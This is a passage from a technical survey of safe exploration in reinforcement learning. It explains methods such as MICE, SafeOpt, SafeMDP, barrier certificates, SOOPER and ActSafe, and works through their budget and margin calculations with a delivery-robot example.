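Gao and colleagues trace part of the problem to the minimum in the update rule. Suppose two actions each have a true expected cost of 0.5, and each estimate is wrong by 0.1, too high or too low with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 0.4 three times out of four, and 0.6 only when both are too high. It averages 0.45, although neither estimate is biased on its own. With ten actions, the average is almost 0.4. The update rule then passes this error back to earlier actions, and the agent favors actions whose costs it has underestimated. Gao and colleagues compared the estimates of two established algorithms with the costs measured over 1,000 episodes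 and found that the estimates were consistently too low.

A method called MICE corrects the agent's cost estimates by keeping a memory of states in which the agent recently incurred a cost. It raises the estimate for any state that resembles those in memory, and adjusts the size of the increase according to how far the estimates have been off. Increasing every estimate by a fixed amount didn't work as well, and adding 5 even led to more violations than adding 3.

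In tests on simulated navigation and running tasks, MICE greatly reduced violations, and its rewards were similar to or higher than those of other methods. On four running tasks, Gao and colleagues report no violations during training. But they count a violation only when the average cost of a run exceeds 25, so an agent could incur some cost in every run without a recorded violation. MICE's memory of unsafe states is also empty until the agent has visited one. For self-driving cars, where collecting such states is too expensive, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data.

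Agents can also forget what they have learned to avoid. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) described this in deep Q-networks, then a leading type of agent. These agents estimate the value of actions with a neural network trained on a store of past experiences. Once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, its new experiences contain no examples of it, and the old examples eventually drop out of the store. The network's estimates can then drift until the agent repeats the catastrophe. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it disappears from the store along with the experience. *Trial without Error* (2017), a study of Atari games, likewise found that ordinary agents learn to avoid catastrophic actions only by trying them, then forget and try them again.

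Lipton and colleagues added a second network, trained to predict whether a catastrophe was near, and kept dangerous states permanently in a separate store. On simple tasks, the agent then avoided catastrophes indefinitely. This worked only if the network learned to recognize danger early enough. When "near" meant just a few steps away, the warning came only after the agent could no longer escape. The network also needed catastrophes to train on, so it could prevent later catastrophes but not the first.

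### A hand-designed measure of danger

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call it a paradox that an agent should learn to be safe without data or a model of the dangerous region. With a cost that is 1 for danger and 0 otherwise, an agent that stops having accidents also stops receiving the signal that taught it to avoid them. They therefore replace this cost with a safety margin, meaning a graded measurement of how far a state is from violation. For avoiding collisions, their measure is

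φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, and ḋ is the rate at which the distance is changing. The designer chooses σ, n and k. A value above zero is a warning.

With σ = 0.1, n = 2, k = 1 and a minimum distance of half a metre, a robot standing still 1 metre from a wall has a φ of −0.65. If it is approaching the wall at 1 metre per second from the same distance, φ is 0.35. A value above zero is a warning, and the robot receives it while still at twice the minimum distance. The algorithm, called the safe set actor-critic, requires each action to lower φ when it is above zero and to keep it below zero otherwise. It learns from ordinary experience how each action changes φ, without predicting the next state.

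In four simulated navigation tasks, the final policies committed no violations, while standard algorithms with a cost limit of zero still committed some. In a driving simulation, costs arose in about 0.5% of cases, which Ma and colleagues attributed to other cars hitting the agent's car after it had stopped. A few violations also occurred early in training, which they list as a limitation.

Those early violations are to be expected, because the formula lets the agent recognize danger, but the agent still has to learn which actions lead to it. Even recognizing danger requires a good deal of prior knowledge. The designers knew that the harm was a collision, gave the agent sensors that measured the distance to obstacles, and chose parameters under which a safe action should always be available. The delivery robot can't use the formula, because its instruments don't show how far away the edge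 is.

### Staying within the limit throughout training

In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) set the stricter goal that every policy the algorithm runs must meet the safety requirement, including policies it tries only to gather information. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. The aim is to make the answers more helpful while keeping their expected harmlessness above a set minimum.

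The method uses no model of the environment. It is "zeroth-order", which means that it finds a direction for improvement by comparing the results of slightly different policies. The gap between a policy's expected harmlessness and the required minimum is its slack. The algorithm maximizes

expected helpfulness + η Σ log(slack)

with one term in the sum for each safety requirement and a small positive weight η. The logarithm falls without limit as the slack approaches zero, so the algorithm is pushed away from the boundary before it gets there. Each round has three steps:

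1. Evaluators judge answers from the current policy. The algorithm estimates the slack from their judgments and subtracts an allowance for error.
2. The algorithm makes small random changes to the policy's parameters, and evaluators compare the new answers with the old ones.
3. It moves the parameters in the direction that looks best, but never so far that any slack could shrink by more than half.

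The algorithm can take the last step safely because it uses a bound, known in advance, on how quickly harmlessness can change. If the slack is 0.2, and expected harmlessness changes by at most 10 for each unit of change in the parameters, then every policy within 0.02 of the current one meets the requirement, including policies nobody has run.

In a small artificial environment, an existing method without this protection broke the requirements in about two thirds of its updates. Chen and colleagues' method never broke them in ten runs at each of two noise levels, but it ended further from the best possible reward. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter language model, adjusting only eight added parameters. The unprotected method exceeded the limit in 43.5% of its updates and reached a helpfulness score of 2.94. The protected method stayed within the limit and raised the helpfulness score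 from 2.39 to 2.74.

Both tests used simulated evaluators. Real ones would have been hard to find because, with the batch sizes used for the language model, each of up to 300 updates requires about half a million judgments. The theory also suggests that the number of judgments grows steeply with the desired precision. For a policy with few parameters, halving the permitted shortfall in performance multiplies that number by roughly 256.

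The guarantee requires several assumptions. The algorithm must start with a policy known to meet every requirement with some slack. Harmlessness scores must lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so no single step can do unlimited harm. Near the boundary, there must always be a change to the policy that increases all the small slacks at once. Even then, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

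Knowing that a starting policy is safe can provide a lot of information. Many of the policies covered by the theory give every action some chance of being chosen, so such a starting policy already takes each action occasionally. If it meets the requirements, these occasional actions do little harm on average. The algorithm then changes how often the policy takes them. Because the requirement applies to an average, a delivery robot trained this way could stay within its limit and still drive onto the metal plate one day.

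### Whether model-free agents can learn safely

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) makes the role of prior knowledge explicit. Its model-free algorithm filters the agent's choices through a learned estimate of cost. The paper proves a limit on expected cost during training that depends only on the accuracy of this estimate. If the estimate is still zero everywhere because the agent has never incurred a cost, the filter won't block anything.

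Adding a model learned from experience doesn't solve this problem, because the argument from the conveyor and shaft worlds also applies to model-based agents. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) presents a model-based learner meant to keep violations during training within bounds, but not to prevent them entirely. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) considers a learner whose data contain no unsafe examples, but which needs a written description of what counts as unsafe in addition to its model.

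An agent that starts with no information about untried actions therefore can't learn safely, whether it is model-free or model-based. A model-free agent can learn safely if it starts with suitable information. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, for example, has no model of its environment, yet with high probability it stays within its limits from the first policy to the last. Sootla and colleagues note that eliminating violations usually takes strong assumptions, such as a partial model or a safe initial policy. To use Chen and colleagues' method, the delivery robot would first need a way of driving that someone already knew to be safe enough.

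## Starting from a policy known to be safe

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers do have a safe but slow way of driving. Its expected cost is below the limit, and the robot can use this slack to try a policy it knows almost nothing about.

### What slack pays for

Let an episode last 100 steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let the expected cost of an episode be at most 10. The safe policy costs 5. An untried policy costs at most 100, which happens if every step goes as badly as possible. Before each episode the robot draws at random which policy to follow, picking the untried one with probability p. The expected cost is then

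100p + 5(1 − p)

which stays within 10 as long as p is at most 5/95, or about 5.3%. The robot can run the untried policy in one episode out of nineteen, even if that policy is as bad as possible.

More generally, with a budget d, a safe policy that costs c₀ and a worst possible cost M, the largest share is (d − c₀)/(M − c₀). It falls to zero as the slack disappears:

| Cost of the safe policy | Slack | Largest share of untried episodes |
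|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 5.3% |
| 9 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0 | None |

The share of episodes in which the robot can run the new policy grows as it learns. Once it can conclude from its data that the new policy has a cost of at most 20, it can run that policy in a third of episodes (5/15). When it can lower that bound to 10, it can run the new policy in every episode.

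This is consistent with the argument from the conveyor and shaft worlds, because the robot still can't tell in advance which untried policies are harmful. It can try them because the designers set a budget that allows some harm.

### What "zero violation" means

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses this random draw in an algorithm for tasks with several competing goals, such as speed and energy use. The paper proves that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm executes has zero violation. But it counts the draw as part of the policy. If the draw picks the untried policy, the robot follows it for the whole episode, and that episode may have a cost of 100, ten times the budget. If the untried policy were that bad and the share stayed at 5.3%, this would happen in about 53 of 1,000 episodes, and the violation would still be zero because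 the average cost over draws would be within the budget.

The proof also covers limits on the cost of a single step, but these also limit only the expected cost. If the limit at some step is 0.1, a safe policy costs 0.05 there, and the worst cost is 1, the share is again 5.3%. A limit on the expected cost of a step is therefore weaker than a rule that no step may exceed the limit.

Whether limiting average harm is enough depends on the kind of harm. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) describes limits on whole episodes as suitable for quantities like total energy consumption, but calls limits at each step indispensable for avoiding accidents and damage.

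The calculation also needs a worst possible cost. The standard formulation that Wachi and colleagues describe sets one by assuming that each step has a cost between 0 and 1. That is reasonable for scraping along a wall but hard to justify for a fall that wrecks the robot. If the designers assign a fall a cost of 10,000, the share drops from 5.3% to 0.05%. At a million it is 0.0005%, and if no finite number is high enough, the share is zero.

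If the designers keep the cap at 100 anyway, the robot can fall and still stay within the budget. If the untried policy always ends in a fall, a robot that runs it in 5.3% of episodes has a less than even chance of getting through the first thirteen episodes without falling.

### Known to exist, or known

In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), the agent starts without knowing the rewards, the costs or the effects of its actions. Under earlier algorithms for this problem, constraint violations could grow with the square root of the number of episodes. Liu and colleagues find that how much an agent can improve on this depends on whether it knows a strictly safe policy, meaning one that satisfies the constraints with some slack, or only knows that such a policy exists.

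Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm never exceeds the cost budget if the agent starts out knowing a safe policy and its cost. The algorithm estimates the cost of each action in each state cautiously, by taking the average cost seen so far and adding a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of tries. The agent may run a policy only if its expected cost, including these margins, stays within the budget.

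At first the margins are so large that even the safe policy's cautious cost estimate exceeds the budget. The agent runs that policy anyway because it already knows the policy is safe. It continues until this estimate falls below the midpoint between the policy's true cost and the budget. In the example, that midpoint is 7.5. From then on, policies that differ slightly from the safe one also fit within the budget. The agent picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward, which favors actions it has rarely tried. As its margins shrink, it can move further from the safe policy.

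This shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but the constants are enormous. In a world with 20 states, three actions and the same episodes as in the example, the robot would have to follow its safe policy for more than 100 billion episodes under the published formula. Less slack also slows learning, and halving it doubles the leading term in the regret bound.

If the agent knows only that a strictly safe policy exists and what its cost is, Liu and colleagues no longer guarantee zero violation. Their second algorithm penalizes cost and increases the penalty whenever the estimated cost of its policies is too high. It also starts with a stricter cost limit than the real one and relaxes it over time. The agent still breaks the real limit in early episodes, but the total violation stays below a bound that doesn't depend on how long the algorithm runs.

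Safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in this total, as in Wei and colleagues' example of alternating costs, so an agent with "bounded violation" can still exceed its limit in any number of episodes.

### Buying the missing information

Li and colleagues separate the two things that Liu and colleagues' first algorithm needs, the safe policy and its cost. If the robot has the policy but doesn't know its cost, it can simply run the policy and measure. This estimation phase causes no violation, since the policy is safe. Its length is at most about

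8M² ln(4T/δ) / slack²

where T is the total number of episodes and δ the permitted chance of failure. For the example, with a million episodes and δ = 0.05, that is about 58,000 episodes of slow driving before any exploration. With a slack of 1 instead of 5, the phase could take 25 times as long, more than the whole million.

If the robot has no safe policy either, it has to find one by trying policies that may be unsafe. One part of the algorithm searches for policies with low penalties, while another puts more weight on whichever safety limits those policies are breaking. When the policies tried so far leave enough margin below the limits overall, the algorithm stops and builds its safe policy by drawing at random from all of them. Some of them may have broken a limit, so the mixture is safe only because the others make up for them.

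The total violation is at most M for each episode of the estimation phase, so in the example a thousand episodes could add up to 100,000. Li and colleagues call this total constant because it doesn't grow with the number of episodes that follow. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they don't let safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. After this phase, every policy meets the limit with high probability, but the delivery robot might be destroyed before then.

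### Exploring before the task is known

An agent that avoids unsafe actions might learn too little about its surroundings to do well later. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies the hardest case of this problem, where the agent explores without any reward and must then find a good policy for whatever reward and safety limit it receives. The agent starts with a baseline policy that is safe by some margin.

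The agent looks for the policy whose outcomes are most uncertain under its model, among those whose estimated cost plus an allowance for error fits the budget. It keeps part of the slack for random actions. Acting at random with probability 1% at each of two steps adds at most 0.02 to an expected cost measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent stops exploring when even the most uncertain permitted policy is predictable enough.

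The permitted policies can teach the agent about forbidden ones because they include mixtures. Suppose the agent may run a mixture that follows some forbidden policy 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues measure uncertainty in a way that makes the mixture at least 5% as uncertain as the forbidden policy alone. Once the agent has reduced the uncertainty of every permitted mixture below some level, the uncertainty of the forbidden policy can be at most twenty times that level. The agent can therefore learn what a forbidden policy would do without running it full-time.

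In the two kinds of environment studied, the agent needs no more episodes, up to constant factors, than the best known results without a safety limit, so this kind of safety requires little extra data. But the agent still samples the forbidden behavior now and then, as in the earlier calculation, so the result applies only to harms that are tolerable if they happen occasionally.

### Handing back control in the middle of a run

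A draw at the start of an episode is a crude way to use slack, because the robot can't change its mind if things go badly. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let the agent return to its safe policy at any step. Their method, SOOPER, works as follows:

1. The designers train a cautious policy, called the prior policy, in a simulator or on existing data. In training, they add a penalty to the cost wherever the model's predictions are uncertain, so that the policy should stay within the budget even if the real world differs somewhat from the model.
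2. The agent learns a model of its surroundings, made up of several neural networks. Where the networks disagree about what will happen next, the agent treats the model as uncertain.
3. During a real run, the agent adds up the cost so far. Before each action, it estimates the cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy, with a surcharge for uncertainty.
4. If the cost so far and this estimate together stay below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy chooses.
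5. After the run, the agent updates the model and practises inside it. A practice run ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, and the agent is credited with a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would go on to earn. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain places.

Suppose the delivery robot has used 4 of its budget of 10, ignoring discounting. It considers a shortcut, after which it would return to slow driving. The model predicts a further cost of 3, with a surcharge of 2. The total is 9, which is within the budget, so the robot takes the shortcut. On a less familiar stretch of floor, the surcharge is 4 and the total is 11, which exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over.

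In the practice runs, the agent learns to avoid these takeovers when it can earn more in other safe ways. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings in two tasks, the agent kept incurring high costs because it received no signal that the prior policy was taking over.

In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy under one set of physical conditions and let the agent learn under another. For example, the race car's training model left out the interaction between tires and ground. They ran every task with five random seeds and estimated costs by averaging over 128 runs. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning in all five tasks, and performed at least as well as every other method that also stayed within it. SOOPER also worked when it started from a prior policy trained on 2 million recorded steps of a navigation task. According to the project page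 for *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, SOOPER was the only method compared that stayed within the budget throughout a further task, in which the agent saw only small grayscale images.

The most persuasive test used a real remote-controlled car, which received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tires. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, the car roughly doubled its reward while staying within its safety limit, on average over five repetitions. A second version started from a policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps (about ten minutes) of real driving, and also improved within the limit. Hitting a tire counted toward the limit according to the car's kinetic energy, so the car could touch a tire gently and still stay within it.

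The prior policy also helped the agent learn. In a navigation task with a goal half the original size, agents that started from scratch failed to learn within 200 episodes, even when a safe policy could take over. An agent that started from the prior policy, but whose only response to danger was to brake, stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

Wendl and colleagues leave open two problems that matter for the delivery robot. Their guarantee covers expected cost rather than a high probability of avoiding particular states, and their agent is reset after every episode. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) gives guarantees without resets and with limits on every state, for agents that learn how their surroundings respond to their actions.

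### How anyone knows that the policy is safe

All of these methods assume that the starting policy is safe. Li and colleagues suggest a rule-based driving controller that prioritizes collision avoidance and keeps to strict speed limits. Huang and colleagues suggest using a system that engineers have already deployed and verified, a policy that imitates experts, or a policy trained until its cost falls below the limit. On a real machine, that last option would mean running unsafe policies until training produced a safe one.

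A record of runs without harm is evidence that a policy is safe, but collecting it means risking harm before anyone knows whether the policy is safe. Rare hazards can take many runs to appear, so engineers need about 3,000 runs without a fall to rule out a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fall per run with 95% confidence. With a simulator, they need fewer real runs, but they have to know how much the simulator can differ from reality. Wendl and colleagues assume a known bound on that difference.

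The engineers' estimate of the slack must also be accurate. Suppose they believe that the safe policy costs 5 when it really costs 8. The policy is still safe, since the budget is 10. But if the robot runs an untried policy in 5.3% of episodes, and that policy is as bad as possible, the expected cost is 12.8, which exceeds the budget. Li and colleagues' estimation phase guards against this error, because the robot starts exploring only if the measured cost leaves enough slack.

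SOOPER needs still more from its prior policy, which must be able to take over from any state the exploring agent reaches. Wendl and colleagues assume that, with high probability, the prior policy accumulates no more safety cost from any state than the best policy that meets the limit. A record of slow driving near the lift is weak evidence for this assumption. A policy that has never driven fast may be poor at stopping a fast robot, and the agent has no other policy to fall back on. The uncertainty penalty should make the agent hand over early in unfamiliar places, but only if the networks' predictions differ there. If they all make the same mistake, the penalty is small and the agent hands over too late.

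### When the conditions change

A policy correctly judged safe can become unsafe when conditions change. For example, a policy that drives at 2 metres per second and starts braking 3 metres from the edge is safe on a dry floor, but unsafe if water halves the braking force.

For milder harms, the danger is that the learner overestimates the slack. Suppose the safe policy averaged 5 units of harm per episode over 10,000 dry episodes, then 12 over 100 wet ones. Its average over the whole record is 5.07, so it appears to have almost as much slack as before, although it now breaks the limit on its own. Liu and colleagues' cautious margins wouldn't reveal this, because they shrink as data accumulates, however old the data is. In tests of one kind of change, SOOPER stayed within its limits when Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to an eighth of the full range of each command, although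 the prior policy had trained without them. They attribute this to the prior policy being conservative enough to meet the limit even with the disturbances.

Several papers try to adjust the safety rules themselves. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that fixed limits can become unsafe or needlessly strict as conditions change, so it generates new ones from a forecast of those conditions. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) takes a similar approach, after finding that methods for changing environments often focus on reward and neglect safety during the change. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts when an agent will be unable to adapt in time and steers it away from those situations.

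Sudden changes are harder. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) considers abrupt, substantial changes and notes that an agent that must never violate its limits must not forget any safety-critical behavior while it adapts. Forecasts also require relevant experience or prior knowledge. A robot that has driven through many wet days could learn to slow down when its wheels begin to slip. On its first wet day, it will start braking 3 metres from the edge as usual, unless an engineer has programmed it to allow for water.

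## Extrapolating from safe experience

The delivery robot can avoid harm by following a safe starting policy, but to learn about anything else, it must use some of its slack on policies that might do harm. It could explore without harm if its safe experience gave it information about places it hasn't visited. This is possible if the robot measures its safety margin, instead of only recording whether something went wrong, and if the margin changes gradually from one place to the next.

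### A limit on how fast the margin can shrink

Suppose the platform sags slightly more towards its edge, and the engineers fit a sensor that measures the sag. They don't know where the edge is, but they know how much the platform sags there, so they can convert each reading into a margin that is 1 at the lift and 0 at the edge. Let x be the robot's distance from the lift, scaled so that the edge is at x = 1. The true margin is f(x) = 1 − x, but the robot isn't given this formula. It moves slowly enough to stop anywhere.

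The robot does assume a limit L on how fast the margin can change. A function f meets the Lipschitz condition with constant L if, for any two points x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

The margin f therefore stays positive at every point less than f(x)/L away from x, so the robot can certify those points as safe. Plaut and colleagues make a related assumption about a mentor's choices.

Suppose the assumed limit is 2, twice the true rate. By the lift the margin is 1, so the robot certifies the floor up to 0.5. It drives there, measures a margin of 0.5, certifies another 0.25 and drives to 0.75. After the next measurement it can drive to 0.875. Each measurement halves the remaining distance, so the robot can get as close to the edge as it likes without crossing it.

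| Assumed limit L | Certified after one measurement | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 1 (the true rate) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2, beyond the edge | – | – |

Setting the limit too high slows the robot down. With L = 10, it needs 44 measurements to get within 0.01 of the edge, compared with seven for L = 2. But a limit that is too low can destroy the robot. With L = 0.5, the first reading certifies everything up to x = 2, and a robot that heads straight for x = 2 drives over the edge halfway there.

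Smaller steps would have exposed this mistake. At x = 0.1 the robot would have measured 0.9, a drop of 0.1 over a distance of 0.1, twice the assumed limit. But another platform might sag gently up to x = 0.9 and steeply beyond it. Safe measurements can refute a limit that is too low only if the platform exceeds that limit somewhere the robot has been.

A robot can't certify any neighbouring point as safe from a yes-or-no safety label. The label "safe" at x = 0.5 is correct whether the margin there is 0.5 or a millionth, so the robot can't rule out an edge just ahead. Treating the label as a measurement, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, doesn't help, because the value jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge and no finite L holds. On a floor divided into cells one unit apart, L must be at least 1, so the robot has to allow for the label dropping from 1 in a safe cell to 0 in the next. The robot therefore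 can't extrapolate safety from the 0-or-1 cost that Zhang and Guo use.

### SafeOpt

Real sensors are noisy, so the robot never knows its margin exactly. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm that allows for this noise. SafeOpt chooses repeatedly from a finite set of options, such as the settings of a machine, and every option it tries must score above a safety threshold. Sui and colleagues call this task hopeless without assumptions, so they assume that the score changes smoothly enough for a Gaussian process to model it, that it meets the Lipschitz condition, and that the user can supply a seed, meaning at least one option already known to be safe.

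For each option, the Gaussian process gives an estimate and a standard deviation, which grows with distance from the options already tried. SafeOpt combines them into a confidence interval and then repeats four steps:

1. It updates the intervals with the latest measurement.
2. It certifies any option close enough to a certified one, using the lower end of the interval as the margin.
3. Among the certified options, it marks those that might be the best and those where a good reading would enlarge the certified set.
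4. It tries the marked option with the widest interval.

Suppose the estimated margin at some point is 0.6, with an interval from 0.4 to 0.8. With L = 2, the robot can use the lower end to certify points up to 0.2 away as safe. If the margin turned out to be 0.8, it could certify points up to 0.4 away, so another measurement here might expand the known safe area. The algorithm therefore uses the lower end of the interval to decide where the robot may go, and the upper end to judge how much a measurement there might expand that area.

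Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and comes within a chosen error of the best option it can reach safely. The best option overall may be out of reach. If the robot can never measure its margin to better than 0.1, it has to subtract 0.1 from each reading, and with L = 2 it never gets past x = 0.9.

In tests on random functions that matched the assumptions, SafeOpt very rarely sampled a value below the threshold. A simpler variant, which always chose the most promising certified option, was about as safe but sometimes got stuck because it didn't measure low-scoring options near the boundary. Measuring them would have enlarged the certified set.

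Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on data about 1,682 films and data from electrical stimulation of rats with spinal cord injuries. In the film test, a recommendation was safe if the user rated it at least as high as the average of all ratings. In one example that started from a user's top rating for *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all safe, while the fourth from an algorithm without safety limits was unsafe. SafeOpt still made an unsafe recommendation very occasionally, which is expected because a smooth model only approximates people's tastes.

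### Being able to return

SafeOpt can switch from any option to any other, but a robot has to travel between places and might not be able to get back. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extend the method to an agent that knows where each move leads but not which states are safe. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the agent visit a new state only if three things hold:

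- The measurements so far certify the state as safe.
- The agent can reach it from the states it may already visit.
- From there, a path through certified states leads back.

The last condition keeps the agent out of places that are safe in themselves but have no safe exit. For example, a rover might roll gently into a crater whose sides are too steep for it to climb.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in a simulation based on real elevation data for a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a limit of 25. In 525 rounds, it explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and attempted no unsafe move. Without the return condition, the rover soon got stuck. Without the safety condition, it crossed the rim of a crater and eventually tried a slope that was too steep. Without the search for states that would enlarge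 the certified set, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

These results don't test the theorem's guarantee, because the simulation used much narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires. With δ = 0.05 and the term for the model's complexity set to 1, the proof needs intervals of about 90 standard deviations each way even at the first measurement, while the simulation used about 1.4. If the lower end of one of the simulation's intervals lies exactly on the safety threshold, the true value has about an 8% chance of being below the threshold, even when the model is correct. Turchetta and colleagues explain that a joint guarantee over many steps makes the agent very conservative, so they aimed for safety at each step instead. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and useful exploration, and a rover on unknown ground would need suitable settings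 before it set off.

### Safe regions that the agent never finds

An agent that explores this way can't discover a safe region cut off from its seed. Suppose the platform ends at x = 1 and a second one begins at x = 1.2. To certify x = 1.3 from x = 0.9, the robot would need a margin large enough to cover a distance of 0.4 at the assumed rate. With that margin, it would also certify the middle of the gap, which is only 0.2 away. If the assumed rate is a correct limit, the robot never certifies the gap, so it never certifies the second platform.

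If a bridge joins the two platforms, the robot can find it by extending the certified set a little at a time. Otherwise someone has to carry the robot across and give it a second seed. Yang and colleagues likewise expect an agent to explore only the connected region around its starting point, and say it would have to restart inside any other safe region to explore it. The best place to work may be on the second platform, but the robot can't learn this from measurements on the first.

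### Predicting a fall from safe driving

Now suppose the engineers give the robot a floor plan with the edge marked, so it knows which places are harmful but not how well its brakes work. It can test its brakes in the middle of the platform. The distance it needs to stop from speed v is v²/2a, where a is its deceleration. If it takes half a metre to stop from 1 metre per second, a is 1 metre per second squared. The robot can then predict that it would need 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and so would fall if it braked 1.5 metres from the edge, although it has never fallen or driven so fast.

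A few tests won't determine *a* exactly. If they show only that *a* lies between 0.8 and 1.25, the stopping distance at that speed could be anything from 1.6 to 2.5 metres, and a cautious robot allows for 2.5. If further tests, run where the robot is already safe, narrow the range to 0.95–1.05, it needs to allow for only 2.1 metres and can safely use another 0.4 metres of floor.

This prediction depends on two things the robot didn't learn by driving. Someone assumed that the brakes work the same way at higher speeds, and someone told the robot that going over the edge is harmful. From its model of motion alone, the robot could predict that it would fall to the ground below, but it would have no reason to avoid falling.

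### Barrier certificates

Many machines move in ways too complicated for a stopping-distance formula. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, train a neural network to do the same job. The network computes a barrier certificate, a function h that assigns a number to each state and meets three requirements:

1. h is at least 0 in the starting state.
2. h is below 0 in every state that the user has marked as unsafe.
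3. From any state where h is at least 0, the policy leads only to states where h is at least 0, whichever next state the dynamics model allows.

An agent that starts with h at 0 or above therefore keeps it there at every step and never enters an unsafe state. If the delivery robot's policy is to brake, and a is at least 0.8, one such function is the robot's distance from the edge minus v²/1.6. At 2 metres per second, h is 0.5 when the robot is 3 metres away and −1 when it is 1.5 metres away. The negative value means that the robot may already be too close to stop before the edge.

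Luo and Ma build the first two requirements into the form of the function. To enforce the third, their program searches for certified states from which the policy might leave the certified region, then adjusts the network to remove them. The full algorithm, CRABS, starts with a safe policy that earns almost no reward. It repeatedly collects data, improves the dynamics model, trains a certificate for the current policy, and improves the policy within the certified region. While collecting data, the agent considers several experimental actions and takes one only if every next state the model allows is certified. If none qualifies, it follows the certified policy.

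On simulated tasks with two to four state variables, CRABS had no safety violations, while earlier methods had hundreds before they earned decent rewards. The earlier methods had at least 80 unsafe runs even when balancing a simple pendulum. As Luo and Ma point out, those methods learn what is unsafe from unsafe runs, whereas CRABS starts with a hand-made function that marks the unsafe states. The comparison therefore reflects the value of both this information and the algorithm.

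Luo and Ma don't claim a formal guarantee for the whole system. The search for states that break the certificate may miss some, and a neural network's uncertainty estimates may be wrong. The tasks were small but not trivial, because some gave high rewards only near the safety boundary. In one, the agent had to swing a rod as far as possible without reaching 90 degrees.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

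As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ACTSAFE*, apply worst-case planning to whole policies. Their agent knows the cost function but not the dynamics, and it starts with a set of safe policies. As it collects data, it keeps track of which dynamics models are still plausible. In the practical form of the algorithm, ActSafe, it may run a policy π only if

max J_c(π, f) ≤ d

where J_c(π, f) is the expected cost of the policy under model f, the maximum runs over all plausible models, and d is the budget. If the true dynamics are among the plausible models, the true expected cost can't exceed the budget.

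Suppose three models remain plausible for the delivery robot, and they predict safety costs of 4, 6 and 11 for a shortcut. With a budget of 10, the robot doesn't take the shortcut because the worst prediction is over budget, even though the average is only 7. If more driving elsewhere rules out the third model, the worst prediction falls to 6 and the robot may take the shortcut.

An agent that pursues reward from the start may never collect the data that would rule out the third model. ActSafe therefore begins with a phase in which it ignores reward and chooses the permitted policy whose results are most uncertain. It pursues reward only after this phase has enlarged the set of permitted policies. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy in both phases stays within the budget. Like the methods that spend slack, ActSafe limits only expected cost.

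In simulated tests, ActSafe used a Gaussian process model to learn to control a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart. It incurred no safety costs in ten episodes of exploration on each task. A version that planned with only the best-estimate model did incur them, as did an existing exploration method with no safety constraint. The two versions of ActSafe differed only in whether they planned for the worst case, which is good evidence that this planning prevented the harm. The cautious version ended with somewhat lower rewards.

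As and colleagues then tested robots that navigate by camera, using an ensemble of neural networks as the dynamics model. A network with random initial weights can't yet make useful predictions, so they gave every agent 200,000 steps of practice without enforcing safety. After this, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the three methods they compared it with. The practice period supplied less than 5% of the data, but an agent has learned least then and is most likely to do harm. Such practice would be acceptable only where collisions do little damage. The safety budget also allowed a total cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode.

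Safety limits don't always slow exploration. In a harder version of the cart task, ActSafe learned enough in a million exploration steps, while a method without safety limits needed 1.25 million. Yarden As and colleagues suggest that the limits confined the agent to a smaller area, which happened to include the rewarding states.

### Where expansion stops

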